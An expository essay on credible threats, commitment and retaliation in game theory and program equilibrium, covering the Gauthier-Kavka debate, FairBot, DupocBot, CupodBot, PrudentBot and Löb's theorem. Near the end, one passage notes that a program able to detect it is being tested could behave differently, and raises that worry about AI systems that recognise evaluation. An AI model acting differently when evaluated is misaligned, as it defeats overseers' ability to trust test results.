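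Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates the difference with two stories about farmers. In the first, one farmer's crops ripen before a neighbour's, and the neighbour will help with the harvest only if the farmer will help in return. Both gain from the exchange. But once the neighbour has helped, returning the favour would only leave the farmer worse off, and this farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so has no reputation to protect. In the second story, two farms share a lane to the public road. The neighbour whose farm lies further along proposes to stop helping to maintain the shared stretch, reasoning that the nearer farmer needs it and will maintain it alone if necessary. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if the neighbour stops. The neighbour ranks the possible outcomes in the same order as the entrant does, and the nearer farmer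 ranks them in the same order as the incumbent.

A farmer who gets help by making a promise then has to keep it, but a farmer whose threat works never has to carry it out. In the program equilibria above, two CliqueBots keep a binding promise every time they meet, whereas the binding threat in the entry game would take effect only if the entrant came in.

### How repeated games make punishers willing

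Players in a repeated game usually have no way to bind themselves, so a punisher has to want to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that holding a deviator to the minimax payoff forever generally fails this test, because it may hurt the punishers too. James Friedman showed that players can always credibly threaten to return to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, as the grim trigger does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This method is useless in the entry game, because the subgame perfect outcome of a single round gives the entrant 2, which is the payoff it wanted.

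Even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat can do better by not retaliating. Suppose both players use it, and one defects once and then returns to the rule. If the other retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator gets 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on. Ignoring the defection restores cooperation at once, and the player does better that way if the discount factor δ is above 1/3. But tit-for-tat deters defection only if δ is at least 1/3. So whenever the threat works, carrying it out is worse for the player than ignoring the defection, unless δ is exactly 1/3. Rasmusen makes this point for players who don't discount the future at all.

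The remedy is to reward the punisher later. Suppose the same two firms play the entry game in every round, with no fixed end. The entrant stays out as long as the incumbent has fought every entry so far. If the incumbent ever accommodates one, the entrant comes in every round from then on, and the incumbent accommodates it each time. An incumbent facing an entry can fight, which brings −1 now and 4 in every later round, or accommodate, which brings 2 in this round and every later one. Fighting is at least as good if

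−1 + 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ 3/5.

The price war still costs the incumbent 3 points compared with accommodating, but keeping its reputation is worth more.

Fudenberg and Maskin prove a general result about when players will carry out punishments that hurt themselves. With two players, a deviation sets off a fixed number of rounds in which each player holds the other to the minimax payoff, after which they return to the agreement. The punishment may hurt both of them, but a player who breaks it off early restarts it. Earlier proofs, for players who don't discount the future, relied on an endless series of threats in which anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn. Fudenberg and Maskin note that these punishments may have to become more and more severe, which is impossible once players discount the future. With three or more players, their result also requires that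 payoffs can vary independently enough to reward the punishers without rewarding the player they punished. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990), their follow-up, gives conditions under which requiring punishers to be willing excludes no payoffs once the discount factor δ is above a certain level.

These rewards depend on later rounds, and they disappear if the players know which round is the last. Selten's chain-store paradox, published in 1978, concerns a chain with outlets in 20 markets that faces an entrant in each market in turn. The chain will accommodate the last entrant because there are no later ones to deter. The same backward reasoning as in the twenty-round Prisoner's Dilemma then rules out fighting any of the others. With only one round, punishing can't earn a later reward, so a threat like the incumbent's has to rely on binding alone.

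### Intending what it would be irrational to do

Philosophers came to the same problem through nuclear deterrence. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a defender who probably can't prevent a terrible and unjust attack without really intending to retaliate. The intention would very likely work, and retaliation would not do much more harm than the attack. But retaliation would kill innocent people, so if the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

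Kavka argues that the defender would be right to form this intention, even though acting on it would be wrong. We usually judge an intention by the act intended, because the act is usually the intention's only important effect. A deterrent intention also affects the adversary, and if it deters them, the defender never carries out the act.

But Kavka also thinks that a rational and morally good defender can't form the intention to retaliate. Rationally intending an act requires seeing sufficient reason to do it, and the defender sees conclusive reason not to retaliate. Vowing to do it, however firmly, doesn't change that. The defender can instead put someone or something else in charge of retaliation. Kavka lists people known to be eager to punish, machines programmed to retaliate automatically, and the defender's own future self, re-educated to be more vengeful.

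Kavka concedes that these situations are rare among people because bluffing usually works. Programs can't bluff about their responses in these games, because each program can read the other's instructions.

Kavka's paradox is about morality, but it has a counterpart about self-interest, in which forming an intention serves a person's ends but acting on it doesn't. In 1984, David Gauthier defended deterrence by arguing that acting on such an intention is rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs his argument as follows. Intending to retaliate is rational because it serves the agent's aims. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so the rationality of the intention makes retaliating rational too. On this view, an incumbent that had good reason to adopt a policy of fighting would be rational to fight, even at a loss.

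Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, denies that retaliation inherits its justification from the intention to retaliate. Forming the intention and retaliating later are different acts, and one can consistently approve of one and condemn the other. In Lewis's view, it can be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, writes that Kavka and Lewis treat making the threat and carrying it out as separate questions, while Gauthier and Dworkin hold that a legitimate threat needs no further justification when the time comes to carry it out. Lewis also doubts that the puzzle was relevant to the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.

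MacIntosh takes another objection from Mark Vorobej, which starts from Gauthier's own rule that acts inherit their rationality from the best disposition to have. Before an attack, a disposition to retaliate best serves the defender's aims, but afterwards a disposition not to retaliate does, since there is nothing left to deter. Under this rule, retaliating after an attack is irrational, and so it was never rational to intend it. Gauthier could answer that a disposition people drop after an attack won't deter anyone. MacIntosh considers that wishful thinking, because the usefulness of a claim about rationality doesn't make it true. His own solution is that the defender should come to prefer retaliating. Lewis had anticipated something similar and was unimpressed, because he thought acting on an implanted desire that clashes with one's other desires is rational only in a minimal sense.

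By 1994 Gauthier had given up the defence of deterrence. The new test compares the result of keeping a commitment with what the agent would have got by making none. With the payoffs used here, keeping a promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma yields 2, compared with 0 if neither player had been able to promise anything, so keeping it is rational. Carrying out the threat in the entry game yields −1, compared with 2 if the incumbent had never made it, so carrying it out is irrational. Since a rational agent can't sincerely intend something irrational, the incumbent can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier argues that a threat's failure shows that making it was a mistake, however good the odds were, while a promise's success doesn't show that making the promise was a mistake.

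Gauthier allows threats that belong to a general policy. If the chain with 20 outlets adopts a policy of fighting every entrant and k of them enter anyway, it earns 4(20 − k) − k, or 80 − 5k, compared with 40 from accommodating everyone. The policy passes Gauthier's test as long as the chain expects no more than eight entries. Such a policy cannot include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would harm the threatener, if carried out, more than the whole policy could ever benefit it.

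### What code does to the dispute

A later puzzle of Kavka's separates intention from action more sharply. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money before you have to drink, so by morning you have no reason to do it, and Kavka concludes that drinking couldn't be rational. Gauthier thinks a rational person would drink. He also imagines a version in which you spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. If the scholar would accept this as proof of intention, even people who think drinking is irrational should agree that it makes sense to be strapped in.

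MacIntosh applies the same idea to retaliation. Switching on a machine that will retaliate automatically is a different act from retaliating yourself when the moment comes. It is an ordinary act with good expected consequences, and a person can easily intend it.

Submitting a program commits the incumbent to its threat in advance, so it doesn't need to intend a price war or decide whether to start one. Brams and Kilgour argue that Gauthier's original reasoning makes sense only where prior commitments guarantee that the threat will be carried out, and program games assume such a guarantee. Nobody in these games has to choose retaliation, so the question that divided Gauthier from Lewis doesn't come up, and the games don't show that Gauthier was right in 1984. The incumbent still has to decide whether to submit the threat, by weighing the risks as usual.

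Suppose the incumbent thinks there is a probability p that the entrant's program enters regardless, and that otherwise it stays out only if it reads "fight". An instruction to fight is then worth

4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p,

and an instruction to accommodate is worth 2. The threat is worth submitting if p is at most 2/5. With p at 1/10 it is worth 3.5 on average, although one time in ten it produces a price war that the incumbent would have called off. (A fuller calculation would include the chance that the program fights by mistake.) Gauthier's limits on threats don't apply here, because they concern what a person can sincerely intend. A person who could never intend an apocalyptic threat could still submit a program that contains one.

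Moral responsibility also shifts to the moment when the owner submits the program. MacIntosh argues that if a doomsday machine goes off, the retaliation is part of the act of adopting the machine, so its owners are answerable for what it does. Kavka argues that if a nation already has a corrupt intention that protects it, it may be wrong for that nation to give the intention up. The same argument would apply to anyone tempted to withdraw the program.

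All this depends on the program staying as its owner submitted it. Selten remarks in a Nobel lecture that economic models often place long-term decisions at an earlier stage and treat them as fixed when short-term decisions are made, without explaining why. Program games treat submitted code the same way. Whether real code is that hard to change is a separate question.

### Committing first

When the firms in the entry game submit their programs simultaneously, either one could be the one that gives way. If one firm can publish an unchangeable program before the other writes its own, the firm that goes first gets its best possible outcome. An incumbent that publishes "fight" first keeps the entrant out and gets 4. If the entrant publishes "enter" first, the incumbent accommodates it and the entrant gets 2.

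Committing first isn't always an advantage. Rasmusen considers a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, in which Row publicly commits to a strategy for the whole game and then Column does the same. In one equilibrium, Row commits to the grim trigger, and Column commits to cooperating until the last round and then defecting. Column comes out ahead because the grim trigger can't punish a defection in the last round.

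That changes if the first commitment can respond to the second commitment itself. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study absolute commitments, which are irrevocable and can depend on the content of other players' commitments. They have in mind smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically and that everyone can read. Such a contract can check whether the other player has deployed exactly the text it requires, much as CliqueBot does, so it doesn't have to work out how another contract will behave, which is impossible in general.

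In the simplest example, one player owns a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other player, the threatener, can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin because nobody would destroy the world over it, and the payoffs are 0 for the threatener and 1 for the owner. If the threatener can first commit to annihilation unless the owner hands over the coin, the owner hands it over and the payoffs are reversed. Whoever commits first can obtain any outcome that the other player prefers to the worst one they can be threatened with, which in this game means any outcome except annihilation.

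In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives the player who commits first a reason to demand more than equal treatment. A player who publishes CliqueBot gets 2. Suppose the player instead publishes a program that cooperates with probability 0.4 if the other program always cooperates, and defects against every other program. The second player gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 by submitting an unconditional cooperator and at most 0 by submitting anything else. The second player therefore submits the cooperator, and the first gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. As the first player lowers the probability towards 1/3, their payoff approaches 2⅔, leaving the other with almost nothing.

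A player can also use an absolute commitment to punish another player for having a retaliation clause at all. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the letters of last resort, in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. A letter ordering retaliation would normally deter an attack. But suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already committed to striking if it orders retaliation. Ordering retaliation then brings about the attack it was meant to prevent, while forbidding retaliation leaves the country defenceless. If Britain commits first, it can announce that it will order no retaliation if its enemies do the same, and will otherwise attack pre-emptively. The enemies then comply, and both sides can recall their submarines.

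In some games, letting players make absolute commitments leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the players commit in. Landis and Schwartzbach call these games Stackelberg resilient, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. If a game is resilient when a certain number of players can commit, it stays resilient when fewer can. A fast algorithm can check whether a two-player game is resilient if both players see every move, but in general the problem is computationally intractable. Landis and Schwartzbach also compared two published designs for an escrow service, which holds a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. One design is resilient. In the other, the seller can commit first to a program that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, and so to lose the deposit.

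## What counts as provocation when nothing has been done yet?

Axelrod's provocable strategies retaliate for a defection that has already happened. When one program reads another, neither has acted yet, so a retaliation clause has to respond to something in the other program's source code. It may punish a program that would have cooperated or spare one that is about to defect. The main triggers are a difference between the two programs' text, the lack of a proof that the other program will cooperate, a proof that it will defect, and a defection when it is simulated. Some programs also test how the other would treat third parties. These triggers place the burden of proof on different players, and the more lenient ones don't always lead to more cooperation.

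### A difference in text

CliqueBot defects against every program whose source code differs from its own. It never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate back. But it punishes almost every other program, often for differences that don't affect what the program does, such as an extra space. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of a comment, a note to human readers that the computer skips. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other.

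One remedy is to give the program a list of acceptable texts:

```
if other_program is on my_list:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the programmer then has to do all the judging in advance. The program still punishes any cooperator the programmer didn't think of.

Another remedy is to compare the programs' behavior instead of their source code. But as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge point out, no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave alike. The test would also be stricter than necessary, because a player only needs to know whether the other program will cooperate in this encounter, and two programs can both cooperate here while differing everywhere else.

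### No proof of cooperation

FairBot asks for exactly that information, in the form of a mathematical proof:

```
if there is a proof that other_program cooperates with this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

A proof here is a text in a formal language. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof. Barasz and colleagues use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs because any program's text can be coded as a number.

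Strictly speaking, FairBot isn't a program, since no procedure can tell in every case whether a proof exists. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", gets round this by looking only at proofs up to a certain length:

```
for each text of at most k characters:
    if it is a valid proof that other_program cooperates with this_program:
        cooperate and stop
defect
```

Nobody can exploit DupocBot, as long as the axioms prove only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only if it has found a proof that the other program cooperates. The other program then does cooperate, so DupocBot's owner never gets −1.

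DupocBot makes only the opposite mistake. It punishes any cooperator whose cooperation can't be proved in k characters or fewer. If k is very small, that includes even the program that always cooperates. A larger k solves the problem for simple programs, but not for all code. Cooper and colleagues mention that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of large neural networks. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, see an advantage in this strictness, since rewarding only verifiable cooperation gives other programmers a reason to write code that is easy to analyse.

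Checking every text in alphabetical order would take time that grows exponentially with k, but the order doesn't affect the result. A search that starts with the right proof ends in a fraction of a second.

### Why two DupocBots don't wait for each other

When two DupocBots meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Neither is instructed to go first, so it seems that both searches must end without a proof and both programs must defect. A proof of cooperation would apparently have to show that the first program finds a proof that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% predicted defection.

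In fact the two programs cooperate if k is large enough. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this for FairBot, and Critch proved it for programs with a length limit. The proof rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If a proof system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.

Let P be the statement that two DupocBots cooperate with each other. If P has a proof of at most k characters, both programs' searches find it and both programs cooperate, so P is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P.

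The argument behind the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct. The sentence, L, is "If L has a proof, the two DupocBots cooperate."

1. Suppose that L has a proof. One can extend it into a proof that the DupocBots cooperate. The proof of L establishes that they cooperate if L has a proof. One can also prove that L does have a proof, by writing the proof out and checking it line by line. Together these give a proof of cooperation.
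2. If there is a proof that the DupocBots cooperate, both programs find it and cooperate. This is how their authors wrote them.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if L has a proof, the DupocBots cooperate. But that is precisely the sentence L, so the two steps amount to a proof of L.
4. L therefore has a proof. By step 1, there is then a proof that the DupocBots cooperate. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

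Because L refers to itself, the programs don't need an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Neither program has to go first, because the proof exists whether or not either has started looking for it.

With a length limit, the proof must also fit into k characters, which it does for large k because its length grows much more slowly than k. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a proof system can verify one of its own proofs in a number of characters proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a weaker bound that they could prove for a specific system. Nobody has yet worked out how large k must be. Levine (2026) lists this among the field's open problems in *Math for AI Safety* and suggests starting with two particular programs in a weak proof system.

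Two FairBots don't need to be copies to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues consider two written by different authors. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so B is true. If B has a proof, A is true for the same reason. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make "A and B" true, and by Löb's theorem "A and B" has a proof. The two programs can differ in spacing, be in different languages, and even use somewhat different axioms.

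### A proof of defection

A more generous program would cooperate unless it had evidence against the other side. Critch and colleagues call this one CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and Duclaux and colleagues call it CupodBot:

```
for each text of at most k characters:
    if it is a valid proof that other_program defects against this_program:
        defect and stop
cooperate
```

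CupodBot never exploits another program, because it defects only when it has found a proof that the other program defects too. Its only mistake is to cooperate with programs that defect, and how many it cooperates with depends on k, the maximum proof length in characters. With k set to 10, CupodBot cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects fits into ten characters. A billion characters, or some 200,000 pages, would be ample. But if a programmer can make a program's defection hard enough to prove, CupodBot will cooperate with that program at any realistic limit.

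For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot. The argument is the same one that shows two DupocBots cooperate, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If there is a short enough proof that the two CupodBots defect, both find it and defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists.

Two copies of the same program therefore both take the action that follows a successful search, which is cooperation for DupocBot and defection for CupodBot. Neither program reaches its default action, which is what makes DupocBot look suspicious and CupodBot look trusting. Critch and colleagues suspect that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then become transparent to each other, the expectation of defection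 could be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues advise such organisations to move towards DupocBot's policy before becoming transparent.

A trigger can go further wrong if it depends on what the other program would do rather than what it will do. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, meant to prevent exploitation, that defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They thought it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program when k, the limit on the length of the proofs it searches, is large. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement it searches for, which would make it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists regardless of the other program's code.

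The same kind of trigger also works when a successful proof search leads to cooperation. CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". It has less to prove than DupocBot, which must show that the other program cooperates without assuming its own cooperation. Yet no other program can exploit CIMCIC, because if it cooperates and the statement is true, the other program cooperates too. CIMCIC also cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot.

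### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved this for any limit k that the two programs share, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step.

CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged. This doesn't guarantee that they play opposite actions, because exchanging the actions in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof system that both programs use. For example, if the system wrote cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, facts about one action might have slightly shorter proofs than facts about the other, and the limit k could fall between the two lengths.

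Duclaux and colleagues therefore use a proof system that treats the actions alike. It has one symbol for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a valid proof yields another valid proof of the same length. The proofs also have to refer to the programs, so Duclaux and colleagues devised program names that change in the right way when the symbols are exchanged. They then prove the result in three steps.

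1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Each of these statements turns into the other when the actions change places, so both searches succeed or both fail.
2. Suppose both succeed. DupocBot then cooperates and CupodBot defects. But DupocBot has found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true statements, so this case is impossible.
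3. Both searches therefore fail, and both programs fall back on their defaults. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot punishes CupodBot by defecting because it can't prove that CupodBot will cooperate, even though CupodBot does. CupodBot spares DupocBot because it can't prove that DupocBot will defect. As a result, DupocBot's owner gets 3 and CupodBot's gets −1.

### Does it pay to presume innocence?

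The payoffs of the two programs against four opponents, for large k, are as follows:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

DupocBot does at least as well in every column and against all eight programs in the main collection that Duclaux and colleagues studied. It does worse only against a program written for that purpose, such as their DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everything except an exact copy of DupocBot.

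CupodBot can't be part of an equilibrium in which each player submits a single program. The other player can always get 3 by submitting DupocBot, so in an equilibrium they would have to be getting 3 already. CupodBot's owner would then be getting −1, and could get at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects. CupodBot's presumption of innocence therefore can't sustain cooperation here, even though it never leads CupodBot to exploit anyone.

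The payoffs from the two mistakes explain part of this. If a program spares a defector, its owner gets −1 instead of 0. If it punishes a cooperator by mistake, its owner gets 3 instead of 2, and only the other player loses. A selfish owner who takes the other program as given therefore has no reason to avoid wrongful punishment.

The owner can still lose from it indirectly, because the other player chooses a program too. Suppose that player can only write code that DupocBot can't prove anything about. DupocBot will defect whatever the code does, so the player does best by defecting as well, and both get 0. If the player could have made their cooperation provable, both would have got 2. DupocBot therefore gives a player a reason to cooperate only if it can prove that the player's program will.

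### When cooperation is expensive to prove

A program can fail to meet that standard even if it is short, simple and about to cooperate. CupodTrollBot, another program from Duclaux and colleagues, cooperates with everyone except an exact CupodBot:

```
for each text of at most k characters:
    if it is a valid proof that other_program is CupodBot:
        defect and stop
cooperate
```

CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot because it finds no proof that DupocBot is CupodBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. To do so, it must show that the system has no short proof that DupocBot's text is the same as CupodBot's. Proving that the texts differ is easy but not enough, because a system that contains a contradiction can prove anything, including that they are the same. DupocBot therefore has to come close to proving that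 the system contains no short contradictions.

One can always prove that a search for a proof of up to k characters failed by going through every text it tried, but that would take far more than k characters. In some cases, no proof of k characters or fewer exists. For example, a program might search for a proof of up to k characters that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. Finding a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proven statement would be false. The search therefore fails, and the program defects. If k characters were always enough to prove that such a search had failed, they would be enough to prove that this program defects, and the search would have found that proof.

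It is an open question whether CupodTrollBot is such a case. If the proof fits within DupocBot's limit, both programs cooperate and each owner gets 2. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot's owner gets −1. A proof that fits would show that the system can rule out, in about k characters, any contradiction of about k characters, and logicians don't know whether that is possible. Nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed remain undecided for this reason. A DupocBot with a much longer limit than CupodTrollBot's could find a proof, so the difficulty arises when the two programs have similar limits.

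CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it finds a reason to defect, whereas DupocBot cooperates when its search finds a proof. Confirming that the search succeeded takes little computation, because anyone can check the proof. A programmer who expects to meet DupocBots should therefore write a program that cooperates when its search succeeds, rather than by default.

### A defection in a simulation

Oesterheld's ε-grounded program, which came up earlier as a counterpart to discounting, does without proofs:

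```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run other_program with this_program as its input
    play the action it returns
```

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares the program to tit-for-tat. Both start by cooperating and then copy the other side's last move, but the program copies a move made in a simulation.

Under this trigger, the other program only has to cooperate when run; its cooperation doesn't have to be provable. The ε-grounded program therefore works even against a neural network that nobody can analyse, as long as someone can run it. It also responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike, however much their source code differs.

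It still makes both kinds of mistake, though. Against a constant defector it cooperates with probability ε, which loses its owner ε points on average. Against a program that randomises, it can punish a defection that never takes place. If the other program chooses its move by tossing a fair coin, the toss in the simulation is separate from the toss in the actual game, so with ε close to 0, the other program cooperates while this one defects about a quarter of the time. A defection in a simulation may also be retaliation for something else, which becomes a serious problem once there are three players.

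Programs that use proof can cooperate with programs that use simulation, as Oesterheld showed in 2022 for DupocBot and the ε-grounded program. DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates with it. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's action, so it cooperates whenever DupocBot does. A proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would therefore make itself true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Both programs also reach mutual cooperation with CIMCIC. CliqueBot defects against all three, and they defect against it, except that the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates unconditionally.

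### When the reader can't see enough

All these triggers assume that a program can read or run the other one. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that are given only the probability that they are facing each of eight possible opponents. Their adapted DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the opponents it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is at least a threshold α, which works like a legal standard of proof.

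Transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. When the information reflected how programs behave, no equilibrium made mutual cooperation certain until transparency reached 14% for a standard of 0.5, 48% for a standard of 0.8, and 100% for a standard of 1. These figures assume that the proof doesn't fit in the undecided pairings. A lower standard makes cooperation possible with less information, but it gives up DupocBot's guarantee, because the program can now cooperate with an opponent that merely resembles a cooperator.

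A trigger cannot respond to an undetectable deviation, which changes what a program does without changing what the other program reads. If both players can always deviate in this way and each submits a single program, the only equilibria that remain are the base game's pure Nash equilibria, in which nobody randomises.

To see why, take an equilibrium in which player 1's program plays a₁ and player 2's plays a₂. Let x be player 1's best reply to a₂ in the base game. Player 1 can switch to a program that looks the same as the old one but plays x when given the same information. Player 2's program also receives the same information as before, so it still plays a₂, and player 1 gets the payoff from x against a₂. Since the original pair was an equilibrium, the switch can't improve player 1's payoff, so a₁ was already a best reply to a₂. The same argument shows that a₂ is a best reply to a₁, so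 the two actions form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game is the outcome when each player submits a program that always plays their part of it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such player is enough to prevent cooperation. By the first half of the argument, that player's action is a best reply, so they defect. The other player would get −1 by cooperating but can guarantee at least 0 by always defecting, so they defect too.

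Full source code rules out undetectable deviations, because programs that respond differently to the same input must have different texts. The one strength of CliqueBot's crude trigger is that it reacts to every change in the text, so it can't miss a change in behaviour. Tests can miss such a change if the program can detect that it is being tested. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same worry about AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them.

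## Can a program be punished for how it would treat others?

A program's source code shows how it would act against every opponent, including ones it will never meet. A retaliation clause can therefore punish a program for harm it would do to a third party, even if that harm never happens. The clause's trigger is second-order if it depends on how the other program would treat third parties. FairBot's trigger is first-order because it depends only on whether the other program would cooperate with FairBot.

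### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, although its owner would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect that extra point. It adds a check involving DefectBot, the program that always defects:

```
if there is a proof that other_program cooperates with this_program
and a proof, in a stronger system, that other_program defects against DefectBot:
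    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

PrudentBot contains DefectBot's source code and searches for a proof of what its opponent would do against DefectBot, which is not in the game. No program can exploit PrudentBot, because it cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it.

| Opponent | Provably cooperates with PrudentBot? | Provably defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot gets | Opponent gets |
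|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | yes | no | 3 | −1 |
| DefectBot | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |

CooperateBot fails PrudentBot's DefectBot check because it cooperates with every program, including DefectBot. FairBot passes because it would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and so would defect against it. PrudentBot and FairBot then each search for a proof that the other cooperates. By Löb's theorem both find one, so they cooperate. PrudentBot passes its own check for the same reason as FairBot, so two PrudentBots also cooperate.

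### Why the DefectBot check needs a stronger system

PrudentBot looks for the proof of cooperation in Peano arithmetic. For the DefectBot check, it uses PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction. The case of FairBot shows why PrudentBot needs this axiom.

1. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates.
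2. Peano arithmetic can easily prove that DefectBot defects. But this rules out a proof of the opposite only if the system contains no contradiction.
3. To prove that FairBot defects, one must therefore prove that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.
4. PA+1 has the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, so it can complete the proof.

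If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both checks, it would find no proof that FairBot or another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and would defect against both. Using the stronger system, PA+1, for the DefectBot check doesn't prevent Löb's theorem from applying. Peano arithmetic can verify a finished PA+1 proof line by line, so it can prove that the check succeeds without itself assuming the extra axiom.

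Like FairBot, this PrudentBot has no limit on the length of its proofs. Barasz and colleagues expected a version with a length limit to behave the same way, but Critch and colleagues later listed whether such a version exists as an open problem.

### Why involve a third program at all?

PrudentBot could not cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot by looking only at how each program treats PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues prove this for every program that bases its decision only on what is provable about how the other program treats it. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot finds the proof that the program will cooperate and cooperates in return, and Peano arithmetic can prove this too. The program then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate with it. FairBot's willingness to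 retaliate doesn't affect how it treats a cooperator, so a test must involve some other opponent to detect it.

A more natural test would check whether the other program would still cooperate if this one defected. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld calls PrudentBot's test "hacky" because it checks something else. But the more natural test is hard to code. Suppose a program first searches for a proof of "if I defect, the other cooperates", defects if it finds one, and otherwise behaves like FairBot. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended. But FairBot can't prove that this program will cooperate, because it would have to prove that the first search fails, which again requires proving consistency, so both programs defect.

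### Punishment or exploitation?

When PrudentBot meets CooperateBot, its owner gains a point by defecting and CooperateBot's owner loses three. This looks like exploitation, since CooperateBot has not defected against anyone, and Barasz and colleagues defend it as such. They argue that much of the world behaves like CooperateBot, in that it does us no harm and doesn't respond to what we do. In their example, a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. One can write this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Patrick LaVictoire, presenting this work online, adds that an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it. LaVictoire also notes that if the agent cares about the other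 party's welfare, the payoffs are no longer those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

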